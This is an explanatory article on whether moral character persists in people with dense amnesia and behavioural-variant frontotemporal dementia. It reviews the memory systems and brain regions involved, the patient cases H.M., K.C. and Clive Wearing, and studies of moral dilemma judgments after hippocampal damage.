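# Moral character in amnesia and in frontotemporal dementia

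## Which kinds of memory and which parts of moral character are at issue?

Amnesia is a severe loss of memory, usually after brain damage. Dense amnesia removes nearly all of a person's memories of events in their own life but largely spares language, reasoning and general intelligence. Frontotemporal dementia is a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes. Its behavioural variant (bvFTD) first changes conduct, empathy and personality. Families and clinicians have described some people with dense amnesia as being as courteous and principled as before, and fond of the same things. Families of people with bvFTD often report that a husband or mother still remembers a good deal but has become cold, tactless or dishonest.

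Comparing people with amnesia and people with frontotemporal dementia raises the question of whether a person's values depend on remembered episodes or on dispositions that built up slowly and no longer need those episodes. The answer depends largely on what "memory" and "character" mean, because each word covers several things, and brain damage can impair some of them and spare others.

### Kinds of memory

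Episodic memory is the memory of an event as something that happened to oneself. A woman whose uncle taught her to drive may remember the afternoon when the engine stalled at a crossroads and a lorry hooted behind her. Semantic memory is the knowledge of facts and concepts, including facts about oneself. The woman knows that her uncle taught her, that she was seventeen, and that a driver presses the clutch before changing gear. She could know all this without recalling a single lesson, just as people know their date of birth without remembering being born. Psychologists often group episodic and semantic memory together as "explicit" or "declarative" memory. In implicit memory, earlier learning affects behaviour and feeling without conscious recall. The woman presses the clutch without thinking, and she still tenses a little when she comes to that crossroads.

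Endel Tulving proposed the distinction between episodic and semantic memory in 1972. Much of the clinical support for it came from one Canadian patient, Kent Cochrane (K.C.), who had a motorcycle accident at the age of 30. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith et al., 2020) reviews nearly three decades of work with him. He could not relive any event from his life, but he could describe how to change a tyre and could play the piano and chess, without recalling how he had learned any of it.

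These kinds of memory are connected. Semantic knowledge often begins as memory of events and gradually loses its details of time and place, a process that *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* describes as memory becoming "semantised". Someone might therefore learn from a few painful episodes that cruelty is hateful, and still find it hateful after forgetting them.

Trait self-knowledge, or knowledge of what one is like (for instance, generous or shy), is an especially relevant kind of semantic memory. It seems to be partly separate even from knowledge of other facts about oneself. *Sameness and the self* describes D.B., a 79-year-old man who could not recollect anything he had ever done, but whose ratings of his own personality agreed with his daughter's ratings of him.

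Amnesia can affect memory for events before or after brain damage. If the driver suffered brain damage at forty, anterograde amnesia would stop her from forming new memories, so she would not remember giving her daughter a lesson yesterday. Retrograde amnesia would make her forget the afternoon at the crossroads. Many patients have both, in very different proportions. In focal retrograde amnesia, for example, patients lose past memories but learn new things normally or nearly so. The loss can also differ between kinds of memory in the same person. K.C.'s retrograde amnesia for personal events covered his whole life, but his knowledge of famous names and vocabulary was weaker mainly for items that had become current in the five years before his accident.

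### Where the damage lies

Dense amnesia typically follows damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, is part of a larger circuit that includes the fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries the hippocampus's main output; the mammillary bodies, two small knobs on the underside of the brain; and the front part of the thalamus, a relay station near the brain's centre. Damage on both sides to any of several structures in or near this circuit can cause serious episodic memory loss. According to *Time to retire the serial Papez circuit*, the effects are much the same wherever the damage falls, with long-term memory impaired but intelligence, short-term memory and implicit learning spared.

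Damage that looks confined to the hippocampus may extend to other structures. In *Diencephalic integrity explains aspects of hippocampal amnesia*, Argyropoulos, Aggleton and Butler (2026) scanned 38 patients in whom autoimmune inflammation had injured the hippocampus. Compared with healthy people, the patients had a group of nuclei at the front of the thalamus that was about 36% smaller and mammillary bodies that were about 7% smaller. The volume of some of these structures predicted memory scores better than the volume of the hippocampus or its parts did. The team advises caution with the phrase "focal hippocampal damage". These findings make it harder to attribute memory loss to the hippocampus alone. They are less of a problem for the study of character, because a trait that persists in such patients has withstood more damage than was assumed.

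K.C. is the best-known "pure" case of lost episodic memory, but his autopsy, at 62, showed damage in areas that bvFTD affects. Gao and colleagues found severe loss of neurons in both hippocampi, although some parts had survived. They also found an old bruise on the left orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobe just above the eye, and the scar of a stroke further forward in the left frontal lobe.

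In bvFTD the damage begins further forward in the brain. *Anterior Insula Drives Progressive Structural Brain Network Atrophy in the Behavioural Variant* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 82 patients with 80 healthy people and found the greatest shrinkage in the left anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. From there the shrinkage appeared to spread to the orbitofrontal cortex, to reward-related structures beneath the cortex, and to the anterior cingulate cortex on the brain's inner surface. The team inferred this order by sorting single scans by severity of illness, rather than following individual patients over the years. Most accounts of the change in character give a large role to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which contributes to valuation and social emotion and overlaps with the orbitofrontal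 region.

But the hippocampus is on this list too. In the mildest group that Chen and colleagues studied, it had already shrunk, and so had the amygdala, a neighbouring structure involved in emotion. *The neural bases of frontotemporal dementia and primary progressive aphasia subtypes* (Ilchovska, Lockwood and colleagues, 2026) pooled 94 brain-imaging experiments on bvFTD and found both among the affected regions. That finding came from scans of brain structure, and neither region stood out in the pooled scans of brain activity and metabolism alone.

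The two conditions also differ in how they change over time. K.C.'s scans from 1990, 1996 and 2002 showed no visible change, so researchers who tested him years apart were testing much the same brain. In bvFTD the brain changes from year to year, so a statement about what a person has kept needs to specify when it was true.

### The parts of moral character

Moral character is a person's lasting pattern of moral concern and conduct, as distinct from what they know or say about right and wrong. The handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025) defines it in terms of dispositions to think, feel and act morally. Some philosophers have doubted that people have moral character. John Doris and Gilbert Harman argued that situations do far more than traits to determine how people behave, and sceptics often cite a 1928 study in which Hartshorne and May found that children's honesty in one situation had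 a correlation of only about 0.20 with their honesty in another.

That number is weaker evidence against stable character than it looks, because a single act is a poor sample of a person. If single acts correlate at 0.20, the standard formula for pooling measurements gives a correlation of about 0.71 between two averages of ten acts each. In a later study reported in the chapter, students recorded their own honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days, and their averages in one half of the period correlated with those in the other half at between 0.66 and 0.97. Self-reports might only show that people have a steady picture of themselves, but a second team, which had coders classify recorded snippets of speech, also found correlations above 0.47. A wife who says that her husband is "the same man" after his injury is drawing on thousands of acts, and she can be right or wrong about a real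 pattern in his behavior.

Character has parts, and a small example brings them out. A cashier hands a customer too much change.

- The customer knows that keeping the money is wrong. This is knowledge of norms.
- The shop overcharged him last week, and he has to decide whether that makes a difference. This is judgment of cases.
- He minds that the cashier may have to make up the shortfall. This is concern, with the emotion that goes with it.
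- He is short of money himself and has to resist the banknote in his hand. This is self-control.
- He gives the money back, or he does not. This is conduct.
- If a friend asked, he could say whether he is the sort of person who gives it back. This is trait self-knowledge.

Researchers divide moral character in different ways. *Moral character: What it is and what it does* distinguishes three elements: consideration of others, self-regulation, and moral identity, meaning that a person values morality and wants to be moral. Neurologists divide it for a more practical reason, to find out what has gone wrong in a patient. In *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005) considered three possible problems in their patients: a loss of the knowledge of right and wrong ("moral agnosia"), a fault in moral reasoning, or a weak emotional response.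 The patients rated everyday wrongs, such as keeping extra change, about as severely as healthy people did, so Mendez and colleagues looked to emotion for an explanation.

After surgeons removed a tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, the accountant known as E.V.R. performed normally on cognitive tests but lost his social tact, went bankrupt, and lost his wife and friends. Trait self-knowledge can also stop matching conduct. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* describes K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose account of her own personality matched what she had been like before the illness but no longer matched her behaviour. A patient's sincere report that he is kind is therefore weak evidence that he still is.

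These distinctions affect how to read the research because most tests measure only one or two parts of moral character. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) uses "moral decision-making" to mean what patients say about dilemmas and other described cases. It excludes studies that dealt only with cheating or dishonest behaviour because these measure compliance with norms and response to reward. That is a defensible choice for a review, but the 17 included studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a patient steals. Praise for the character of people with amnesia, on the other hand, often concerns manners and conduct at home. Comparing the two bodies of evidence risks comparing the judgment of patients with neurodegenerative diseases with the conduct of people with amnesia.

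### What a double dissociation can show

Neuropsychologists infer function from damage by looking for dissociations, in which one ability is lost and another remains. Suppose a man with amnesia cannot recall his breakfast but judges a theft just as his neighbours do. This single dissociation proves little on its own, because recalling breakfast may simply be the harder task, and almost any injury would then impair it first.

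The argument becomes much stronger if other patients show the reverse, recalling breakfast well but judging theft abnormally. Difficulty cannot explain both patterns, since the same task would have to be both harder and easier than the other. Together, the two patterns are called a double dissociation. In the textbook example, damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, impairs the production of speech, whereas damage to Wernicke's area, in the temporal lobe, impairs the understanding of it.

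Dense amnesia and bvFTD seem to show a double dissociation between episodic memory and moral character. To establish this, researchers would have to give both groups the same tests and confirm that the spared ability in each group is intact. The second requirement is hard to meet in bvFTD, where clinicians usually describe memory as "relatively" spared.

Even a perfect double dissociation would show only that two abilities are partly independent, not where either is stored. Suppose a shop sells over the counter and by telephone, and keeps all its goods in one storeroom. A dead telephone line would stop only telephone orders, and a jammed front door would stop only counter sales. Someone who saw only the sales figures would see a perfect double dissociation, and might conclude that the shop kept separate stocks near the telephone and the door. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*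 makes the same point about the mind, using two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Similarly, bvFTD might destroy a person's values, or it might leave them intact but stop them from affecting feeling and action. The patient's behaviour could look the same either way.

Damage can also produce behaviour that no part of the healthy system was there to prevent. In an interview for Web of Stories, the psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example of a radio that howls when someone removes a component. It would be a mistake to call the component a howl suppressor, because removing it changes the conditions under which all the remaining parts work. Similarly, if a patient begins to make crude remarks after frontal damage, it doesn't follow that the damaged tissue had been suppressing them.

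A more radical criticism is that double dissociations can arise by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2022) modelled a process with an artificial neural network that had a single mechanism, and still obtained apparent double dissociations. They attributed these to the tails of a bell curve, because among many damaged networks a few will do unusually badly on one task and a few on the other. This is a serious worry about celebrated single patients, whom researchers notice because they are extreme. It has less force against a difference that recurs across whole groups with the same diagnosis, such as the difference in conduct between people with bvFTD and people with Alzheimer's disease.

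Inferences from abilities that survive brain damage are more reliable. Gao and colleagues reason that a badly damaged region is unlikely to be critical to an ability that remains intact. If K.C.'s moral judgment was normal, it probably did not need the parts of the hippocampus that he had lost. But he was 30 when he crashed and had grown up with a working hippocampus, so his case provides evidence about whether an adult can keep values without episodic memory, but hardly any about whether a child could acquire them without it.

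Drawing conclusions from lost abilities is harder than drawing them from preserved ones, especially in bvFTD, where several regions shrink together. If empathy declines while the insula, the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal pole are all losing tissue, a correlation between empathy and any one of them may reflect damage to the others. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* warns of this false localisation and recommends checking each region's supposed role in other patient groups and in healthy people.

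## What do the records of people with dense amnesia say about their character?

Most of the evidence about character in dense amnesia comes from descriptions by researchers, doctors and relatives. Five people come up repeatedly: H.M., K.C., D.B., the musician Clive Wearing, and a former sailor whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called J.G. It is easy to read too much into these descriptions. A remark that a patient is "the same as ever" can mean that he has not changed in the years since his injury or that the injury did not change him, and showing one does not show the other.

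### H.M.

Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. until his death in 2008, had epilepsy that caused more than fifty major convulsions a year. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus and the amygdala. Afterward H.M. had a major convulsion only once every two or three years, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events and learned hardly any new facts. According to PBS NewsHour's *What a Missing Section of One Man’s Brain Taught Science About Memory* (2013), he never learned the name of the psychologist Brenda Milner, who worked with him for three decades.

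He had also lost more of his past than researchers first believed. In *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) thought he could still recall incidents from his schooldays and early jobs, and that his memory was vague only for the two years before the operation. Later testing found a gap of eleven years. Suzanne Corkin, an MIT neuroscientist who studied him for nearly half a century, once asked him for his favourite memory of his mother. He answered that she was just his mother, and he could not describe a single event involving either parent.

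Milner and colleagues concluded that H.M. had kept all the social graces of his youth. During a two-week stay at MIT in 1966, he was quiet and seemed at ease, except that he kept apologising for what he feared were lapses in manners, such as forgetting the name of someone he had just met. On three nights he rang for the nurse and asked her, with many apologies, where he was and how he had got there.

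His attachment to his parents also showed on that trip. His mother was in hospital for a minor operation, and he had visited her that morning. He remembered none of the visits, but on the drive to Boston he kept saying that he felt uneasy and wondered whether something was wrong with one of his parents, though he could not say which. By the next day he no longer felt uneasy or had any idea that someone in the family was ill. The worry lasted about as long as his knowledge of its cause, but he remained disposed to worry about his parents, since news of an illness could set it off again.

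Corkin later described him as altruistic and courteous, with a conscience and high moral standards in his own conduct. For example, when they walked across the campus, he would cup her elbow to guide her along the pavement. When asked about Scoville, he said he was glad that what the surgeon had learned from him had helped other people. He had once dreamed of becoming a neurosurgeon, but he said his glasses ruled it out because blood might spurt onto the lenses and make him miss his target and harm the patient.

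These stories are better evidence of concern for others than of self-control, because H.M. had few chances to behave badly. He lived with his parents, then with a relative, then in a nursing home, and someone else made most of his decisions. His pleasure in helping science is still informative, because he could only have learned after the operation that he was helping. Milner thought this knowledge had somehow become embedded over the years. If she was right, he slowly absorbed a new fact into an outlook he already had.

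Some of the record fits less well with the picture of a gentle man. After his father died suddenly in December 1967, H.M. became irritable and one evening rushed out of the house in anger. An uncle had taken, as a legacy, some of the prized guns that H.M. had kept in his room for years and often talked about. He calmed down once the guns were returned to their place. Anyone might be furious to find treasured belongings gone for no reason he could discover, so this episode is weak evidence against his character, and it is good evidence that his attachment to the guns had lasted. But on PBS NewsHour, Milner and Corkin also described other, occasional outbursts in a man who was usually friendly and seemed happy.

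The surgery removed both of his amygdalae, and this loss may explain part of what observers took for an even temper. He rarely mentioned hunger, reported no headaches or stomach aches, and showed no apparent interest in sex. In one experiment he rated his hunger the same before and after a meal. Corkin suspected that losing the amygdalae had dulled his sense of his own bodily states, and she raised the possibility that it also explained why he looked at his ageing face in the mirror without distress.

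Corkin also explained H.M.'s moral standards by saying that the operation had spared his orbitofrontal cortex. After he died, the anatomist Jacopo Annese and his team cut his brain into thin sections. In *Postmortem Examination of Patient H.M.’s Brain Based on Histological Sectioning*, Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014) reported a small, sharply bounded lesion in the left orbitofrontal cortex and widespread damage to the deep white matter. Annese thought that Scoville had very likely made the orbitofrontal lesion during the surgery, as UC San Diego announced at the time. In an interview published by Medical Xpress (2014), Corkin said that the lesion's cause was unknown and that it was unclear whether it had affected his behaviour. If Annese was right, H.M. had the lesion throughout the decades in which people praised his manners, so a wholly intact orbitofrontal cortex can't explain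 them. Most of the region did survive, however, and the lesion was on one side only.

It is much harder to find out what he was like before 1953. A review of Corkin's book in Scientific American describes a shy, intelligent young man. In an interview for PBS's *The Man Who Couldn't Remember*, Corkin said he had worked on an assembly line at Royal Typewriter until his seizures made it too dangerous, and then stayed at home with his parents on very high doses of anti-epileptic drugs. "Shy" before and "quiet" afterwards are consistent, but they don't show whether his kindness or honesty changed.

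### K.C.

K.C. is the clearest exception. His accident in 1981 injured his thalamus and amygdala as well as his hippocampi and left frontal lobe. He could not relive anything from his past, but he knew some facts about it, such as that he had had a brother who had died.

Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Social Glue*, describe him as very polite, cooperative and friendly, able to work out what other people think and feel, but also tranquil and reserved, and say he rarely started a conversation. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, say that before his amnesia he was a bit of a daredevil, a roadie for rock bands who drank and sometimes behaved rashly, especially on motorcycles. Gao and colleagues add late nights in bars, trips to Mardi Gras with fraternity brothers, and a string of accidents. After 1981 he was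 calm, content and quiet, and when researchers asked him to describe himself, his description fit this later personality.

The loss of episodic memory could have caused this change, but so could several other things. K.C. had frontal damage and was slow in thought and movement. He no longer had his job at an engineering plant, and his social life shrank to his family and his parents' friends. He also grew older, and many people who take risks at 30 are calm by 60 without any injury. His brain had also been injured before he developed amnesia. As a boy or adolescent he was hit by a bale of hay, which put him in hospital, left him needing anti-seizure drugs and kept him out of school for a year. He had other head injuries too.

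Amnesia alone is unlikely to explain the calm, because other people with amnesia did not become calm. Craver and colleagues point out that no study has documented an "amnesic" temperament. Davidson's team also studied D.A., who lost much of his memory in 1993 after a herpes infection of the brain. They report that he stayed warm and gregarious and kept a keen sense of humour, which he used to cover for his memory loss.

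K.C. changed mostly in temperament, becoming less bold and less sociable. None of these accounts describes him as less honest or less kind than before, but they contain almost nothing about how honest or kind he had been. His case is therefore strong evidence that personality can change in someone who develops amnesia, but weak evidence either way about moral concern.

### D.B., Clive Wearing and J.G.

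D.B. lost his memory in his late seventies, when his heart stopped and his brain went without oxygen, but he could still talk sensibly about the future of the world. Most of the research on him concerns what he knew about his own traits, and the best evidence about his character is that his daughter's ratings of him agreed with his own. This evidence is limited because, if she rated him as he was after the illness, the agreement means that he knew what he was like by then, and the illness could still have changed him. Much less has been published about his manners, his tastes or the people he loved.

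Clive Wearing, a British conductor and scholar of early music, caught herpes encephalitis in 1985, at 46. The infection destroyed most of his hippocampus on both sides and left him with a span of awareness often shorter than a minute. He filled diaries with entries saying that he was now awake for the first time. He still loved his wife, Deborah, and greeted her with joy whenever she came in, even if she had been gone only a few minutes. He could still play the piano and conduct a choir through music he had known before.

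Other people with severe amnesia have described feeling, like Wearing, that they had just woken. Neurologists in Toulouse report such cases in *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, including one person who compared it to waking from a three-minute nap. The feeling also accounts for some of Wearing's behaviour that looks tactless. In cafés he would ask strangers whether they were the Prime Minister or the Queen of England. Deborah's explanation was that each was the first person he had seen since "waking", so he presumed that they must be important. If she was right, the question was a reasonable guess from very little information.

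Forgetting the last few minutes does less to explain Wearing's dramatic gestures and loud exclamations, which Craver and colleagues regard as a possible sign of poor impulse control. Herpes encephalitis often spreads from the temporal lobes to the underside of the frontal lobes, where damage can impair impulse control. But D.A., who had the same disease and whose scans showed lost tissue in the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides, behaved appropriately in company. Damage in this region evidently doesn't always cause behavior like Wearing's. The extent of the damage may matter, and so may Wearing's history as an energetic performer before he fell ill.

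J.G., the subject of Sacks's essay "The Lost Mariner", had Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1, and that involves damage to the mammillary bodies and the thalamus. When Sacks met him in 1975, J.G. was 49 but believed that he was 19 and that the year was 1945. Sacks found him friendly and quick-witted but adrift, and wondered whether his life had become mere "Humean froth", a reference to David Hume's picture of the self as a bundle of passing perceptions. When Sacks asked the nuns who ran the home whether J.G. had a soul, they told him to watch J.G. in chapel. There Sacks saw him absorbed in the Mass, with a steadiness of attention that puzzles and games had never drawn from him. J.G. also came to enjoy tending the garden.

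Sacks believed J.G.'s behavior in the chapel showed that feeling and moral seriousness had outlasted his memory. A more modest reading is that J.G. could follow the Mass without remembering what came before, because he had known it since childhood and each part leads to the next. Either way, something he had cared about still absorbed him. However, the essay is the weakest of the five records, because Sacks wrote it for general readers and admitted in his private journals that he had invented details in some of his case histories.

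### Stable since the injury, or the same as before it?

There is fairly good evidence that character can stay steady through decades of amnesia. Accounts of H.M. from 1968, the early 2000s and after his death all describe a quiet, courteous, good-humoured man. K.C. stayed calm from his accident until his death in 2014.

The agreement about H.M. is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the accounts come from the same few people. Corkin co-wrote the 1968 account and was still describing him in 2013. According to The Nation, she effectively became his guardian as his relatives died, and she told MIT News that he was "a hero". Someone so attached to a patient may notice his courtesy and forget his sulking. But she also knew him better than anyone else did, and she and Milner reported his outbursts, which is evidence of their candour.

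The evidence that patients keep the character they had before the injury is much weaker. Researchers seldom meet patients before the damage, and nobody had rated H.M.'s or K.C.'s character beforehand. Families' memories of what the person was like are useful, but grief can make them more favorable. The evidence is also mixed. D.A.'s warmth seems to have lasted and H.M.'s reserve probably did, but K.C.'s boldness did not.

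Their living conditions make both questions harder to answer. After his father's death, H.M. spent his weekdays at a state rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard for display. A protected routine with few decisions and few strangers gives people little opportunity to be dishonest or reckless, and would make many seem steadier than they are. But confinement and dependence could just as easily make a person irritable.

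Patients with amnesia may also have damage outside the hippocampus, which isn't always visible as missing tissue. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) describes three large bundles of fibres that link the hippocampus directly with the vmPFC. Injury to the hippocampus may partly or completely sever some of these links. A change in a patient's conduct may therefore result from a disconnected vmPFC rather than from memory loss.

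### What happened to their friendships

Friendship depends partly on character and partly on remembering one's friends, and most of these people lost friends. H.M.'s friends drifted away after his operation. In the nursing home, he and certain other residents came to prefer one another's company. Davidson and colleagues call these relationships "quasi-friendships". Another patient, N.A., lost his friends but stayed close to his mother, learned to get along with her new partner, and became popular at his day centre. Wearing had no friends left, because he would have forgotten who they were.

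Davidson's team gave a standard questionnaire about social ties to K.C.'s mother and D.A.'s wife, and compared their answers with those of 20 healthy older men. K.C. had five close relationships and D.A. had six. The healthy men averaged about ten but ranged from two to 22, so neither patient was abnormal. About four-fifths of each patient's close ties were with immediate family, compared with about half for the healthy men. K.C. had made no new close friends in three decades, while the healthy men had made about five. D.A. had made one in two decades, while they had made about three. With only two patients and such varied controls, none of these differences was statistically significant. The patients did differ clearly from the healthy men in activities such as visiting neighbours, volunteering and attending religious or community groups, where both had the lowest possible score.

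The third patient, H.C., lost much of her hippocampus on both sides after a probable lack of oxygen when she was a week old, and never developed normal episodic memory. At 23 she was cheerful, agreeable and engaged to be married, with seven close relationships compared with an average of eight for women her age. Her history, unlike K.C.'s, bears on whether a child needs normal episodic memory to become a considerate adult, and it suggests that a child may not. However, amnesia from infancy is often milder than amnesia that begins in adulthood, and H.C. also had normal knowledge of facts and a family that worked hard to get her out into the world.

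Losing friends is poor evidence that a person with amnesia has lost his character. He may ask after a friend's father who died last year, and he cannot join in talk about old times or yesterday's news. Friends may drift away because of this even if he is as fond of them as ever. K.C. still had one old friend who visited once a year. When a researcher asked K.C. whether he was lonely, he said no. Other people with amnesia, perhaps those more aware of what they have lost, may well be lonely.

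## Do people with amnesia judge and treat others as healthy people do?

The case histories depend on what observers happened to notice, whereas experiments can compare how people with amnesia and healthy people answer the same questions. Researchers have run such experiments on moral dilemmas, opinions of strangers and gifts of money. People with hippocampal damage answered easy moral questions much as healthy people did, but in most studies they were less willing to approve a harm that would prevent a greater one. They also judged strangers more extremely based on a single act, and a sad story did not make them more generous.

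### Killing one person to save several

McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested five men with damage to the hippocampus on both sides and 11 healthy men of similar age and intelligence. The patients were between 27 and 70 years old and had fallen ill four to nine years earlier, when their immune systems attacked the hippocampus. On average, their hippocampi were about 17% smaller on the left and 12% smaller on the right than those of the healthy men. The scans showed no reliable tissue loss elsewhere, and the amygdalae were of normal size. But Argyropoulos and colleagues later found a shrunken thalamus in people with a similar illness, so these patients may also have had damage outside the hippocampus that the scans didn't show.

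These men had much milder amnesia than H.M. or K.C. When they described events from their own lives, they gave about a third fewer details of the event itself than healthy people did (33 against 51), but as many background facts. Their results may not hold for people with dense amnesia.

Each man read 50 short stories of four kinds on a screen, with himself as the main character. Every story ended with a question that began "Would you", and he pressed a button to answer yes or no.

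| Kind of story | Number | Example of the action | Patients who said yes | Healthy men who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moral question | 18 | Steer a harvester towards the bigger crop of turnips | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal moral question | 11 | Keep the cash from a rich stranger's lost wallet | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal question, little conflict | 8 | Leave an injured hiker by the road to protect the car's leather seats | 0% | 2.7% |
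| Personal question, high conflict | 13 | Shoot a dying sailor so that the rest of a submarine's crew have enough oxygen | 33.8% | 65.0% |

(The percentages are averages for each kind of story, not for the example.)

The two groups differed reliably only on the high-conflict stories, where the patients approved the killing in four or five of the 13 on average and the healthy men in eight or nine. Approving harm to one person to save more people is called a utilitarian response. Philosophers call the refusal deontological, after the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm.

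Confusion can't explain the difference, since the patients answered the other 37 stories normally and nobody reported losing track of the plot. The patients didn't rush their answers either. They took about 36 seconds over a high-conflict story, compared with 30 for the healthy men, although this difference was not statistically significant.

McCormick and colleagues took their stories almost word for word from *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007). In that study, six people with damage to the vmPFC on both sides approved the utilitarian option 70.5% of the time, more often than healthy people did. McCormick's team therefore described the two kinds of damage as having strikingly opposite effects.

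The gap between the two patient groups is large. But the 70.5% approval rate of the six people with vmPFC damage is only slightly above the 65.0% of McCormick's healthy men, and those six varied widely. They would hardly have stood out as unusually utilitarian in McCormick's study. The claim that the effects are opposite depends on comparing each patient group with its own healthy controls, who came from different studies and had different approval rates.

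### A changed value or a missing picture?

These men may have refused because the illness made them care more about not doing harm and less about how many people lived. Or they may have felt the same aversion to killing as anyone else but could not easily picture the outcome that might have outweighed it.

McCormick and colleagues favour the explanation that people with amnesia judge differently because they have trouble picturing the scene. They start from the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which holds that the thought of killing someone provokes an immediate emotional aversion, which then competes with slower reasoning about the lives saved. They propose that healthy people picture the scene and its consequences, including the survivors, and that this helps them overcome the aversion. Damage to the hippocampus makes it harder to construct a coherent scene, so people with this damage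 judge according to the aversion. People with vmPFC damage also have trouble constructing scenes, but on this account they lack the aversion as well, so they judge by the number of survivors.

The men's own explanations fit this account. After the task, the healthy men typically described their horror at the killing and then the good of saving several people. They also developed rules during the task, such as that a sacrifice was acceptable if the victim was a fatally wounded soldier, or if they were an elected leader responsible for everyone's welfare. They said they had pictured the high-conflict stories especially vividly. The patients mostly said they had not, and that they had relied on a gut feeling about what was right in each story.

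Memory loss is a simpler explanation for the missing rules. To develop a rule over 50 stories, a person has to remember some of the earlier ones and how he answered them. A patient who has forgotten them has only his first reaction to each dilemma to go on, however well he can imagine the scene. The interview also relied on memory, so some patients may have had reasons that they had forgotten by the end.

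McCormick's team also measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal because the fingers sweat slightly more. On their standardised scale, the patients averaged 0.28 for the stories with no moral question and 0.68 for the high-conflict dilemmas, while the healthy men averaged −0.26 and −0.01. Both groups reacted more strongly to the high-conflict dilemmas, by broadly similar amounts. But the patients were more aroused throughout, including by the stories with no moral question. Higher arousal alone therefore can't explain why their answers differed from the healthy men's only on the high-conflict dilemmas.

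Another problem is that poor visualisation could just as well have led to the opposite result. Other researchers had found that picturing a scenario changes healthy people's moral decisions, and one might expect someone who can't picture the victim to feel less aversion and become more utilitarian. McCormick and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their explanation fits their result, but the result would have been hard to predict.

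Other researchers have had mixed results. Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, also gave moral dilemmas to people with hippocampal damage, but found them no more likely than healthy people to reject harmful acts. McCormick's team suggested two reasons. Craver's team had asked what was "morally acceptable" instead of "what would you do", which may have led to less emotional, more abstract answers. Craver's patients also had damage beyond the hippocampus, possibly including the amygdala.

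Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, asked people with amnesia and healthy people to judge harmful actions, and phrased the moral question either personally or abstractly. They expected the patients to differ from healthy people only when the question was personal, because a personal question should encourage people to imagine themselves in the situation. The wording made no difference to either group. With one exception, the patients approved the utilitarian option less often than healthy people, and they rated the actions as more emotionally intense.

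This result makes wording an unlikely reason for the disagreement with Craver's team, but wider damage could still explain it. Verfaellie's one exception was a patient whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides. If the amygdala contributes to the aversion, losing much of it might cancel the effect of the hippocampal damage. Verfaellie and colleagues conclude that people need to simulate events mentally to weigh an action against its outcome. Their study gives better evidence that these patients make fewer utilitarian judgments than it does for that explanation, because the one prediction they drew from the idea of simulation was wrong.

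According to Big Think, Jack van Honk and colleagues tested five people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic illness, who had damage to the basolateral part of the amygdala on both sides. Compared with 11 healthy people, they more often refused to sacrifice one person to save several. Damage outside the hippocampus can therefore produce the same pattern. McCormick's patients had amygdalae of normal size, but the researchers accept that the amygdala's connections with the hippocampus may have changed.

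On balance, the evidence suggests that the patients kept their values. They agreed with the healthy men wherever doing wrong would bring no great benefit to others. On the hard dilemmas, they gave an ordinary reason for refusing, that it felt wrong to kill, and the healthy men also refused about a third of the time. It is much less certain that the patients refused because they could not picture the outcome. McCormick and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help to test this by showing patients each scenario and its outcome in pictures that stay in view throughout. If their answers then moved towards those of healthy people, that would be good evidence that difficulty picturing the outcome had caused the refusals. If they did not, a change in values would become more likely. Even then, nobody knows how these five men would have answered before they fell ill.

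Answers to hypothetical dilemmas are also limited evidence of character. Hardly anyone has to decide whether to shoot a dying sailor, and thoughtful people disagree about whether it would be right, so neither answer is a sign of good or bad character. An answer given in a laboratory may not predict what the person would actually do.

Research on patience also gives a particular reason for caution with hippocampal damage. Patt (2023) studied how people trade the size of a reward against the wait for it. When people with hippocampal damage experienced the outcomes of their choices, they kept choosing the delayed reward even as the delay grew longer. Patt concludes that the hippocampus is critical when people experience the outcomes of such decisions, but not necessarily when the outcomes are hypothetical. If moral choices are similar, a patient could answer a questionnaire normally and still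 act differently from other people when something was at stake.

### What relatives noticed

McCormick and colleagues also asked a close relative of each of their five patients to rate him twice on a seven-point scale, first as he had been before his illness and then as he was at the time of the study. The relatives had known the men for 32 years on average, but they relied on memory for the first rating, years after the men had fallen ill.

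On average, the men had become more easily overwhelmed (by 2.4 points) and more dependent (by 2.0). They also had less stamina and less initiative and were more withdrawn from other people (1.8 points each). The men themselves mostly said that they had become more emotional and more nervous in company. The five men differed widely. For example, the standard deviation of the change in stamina was 2.5 points, larger than the average change.

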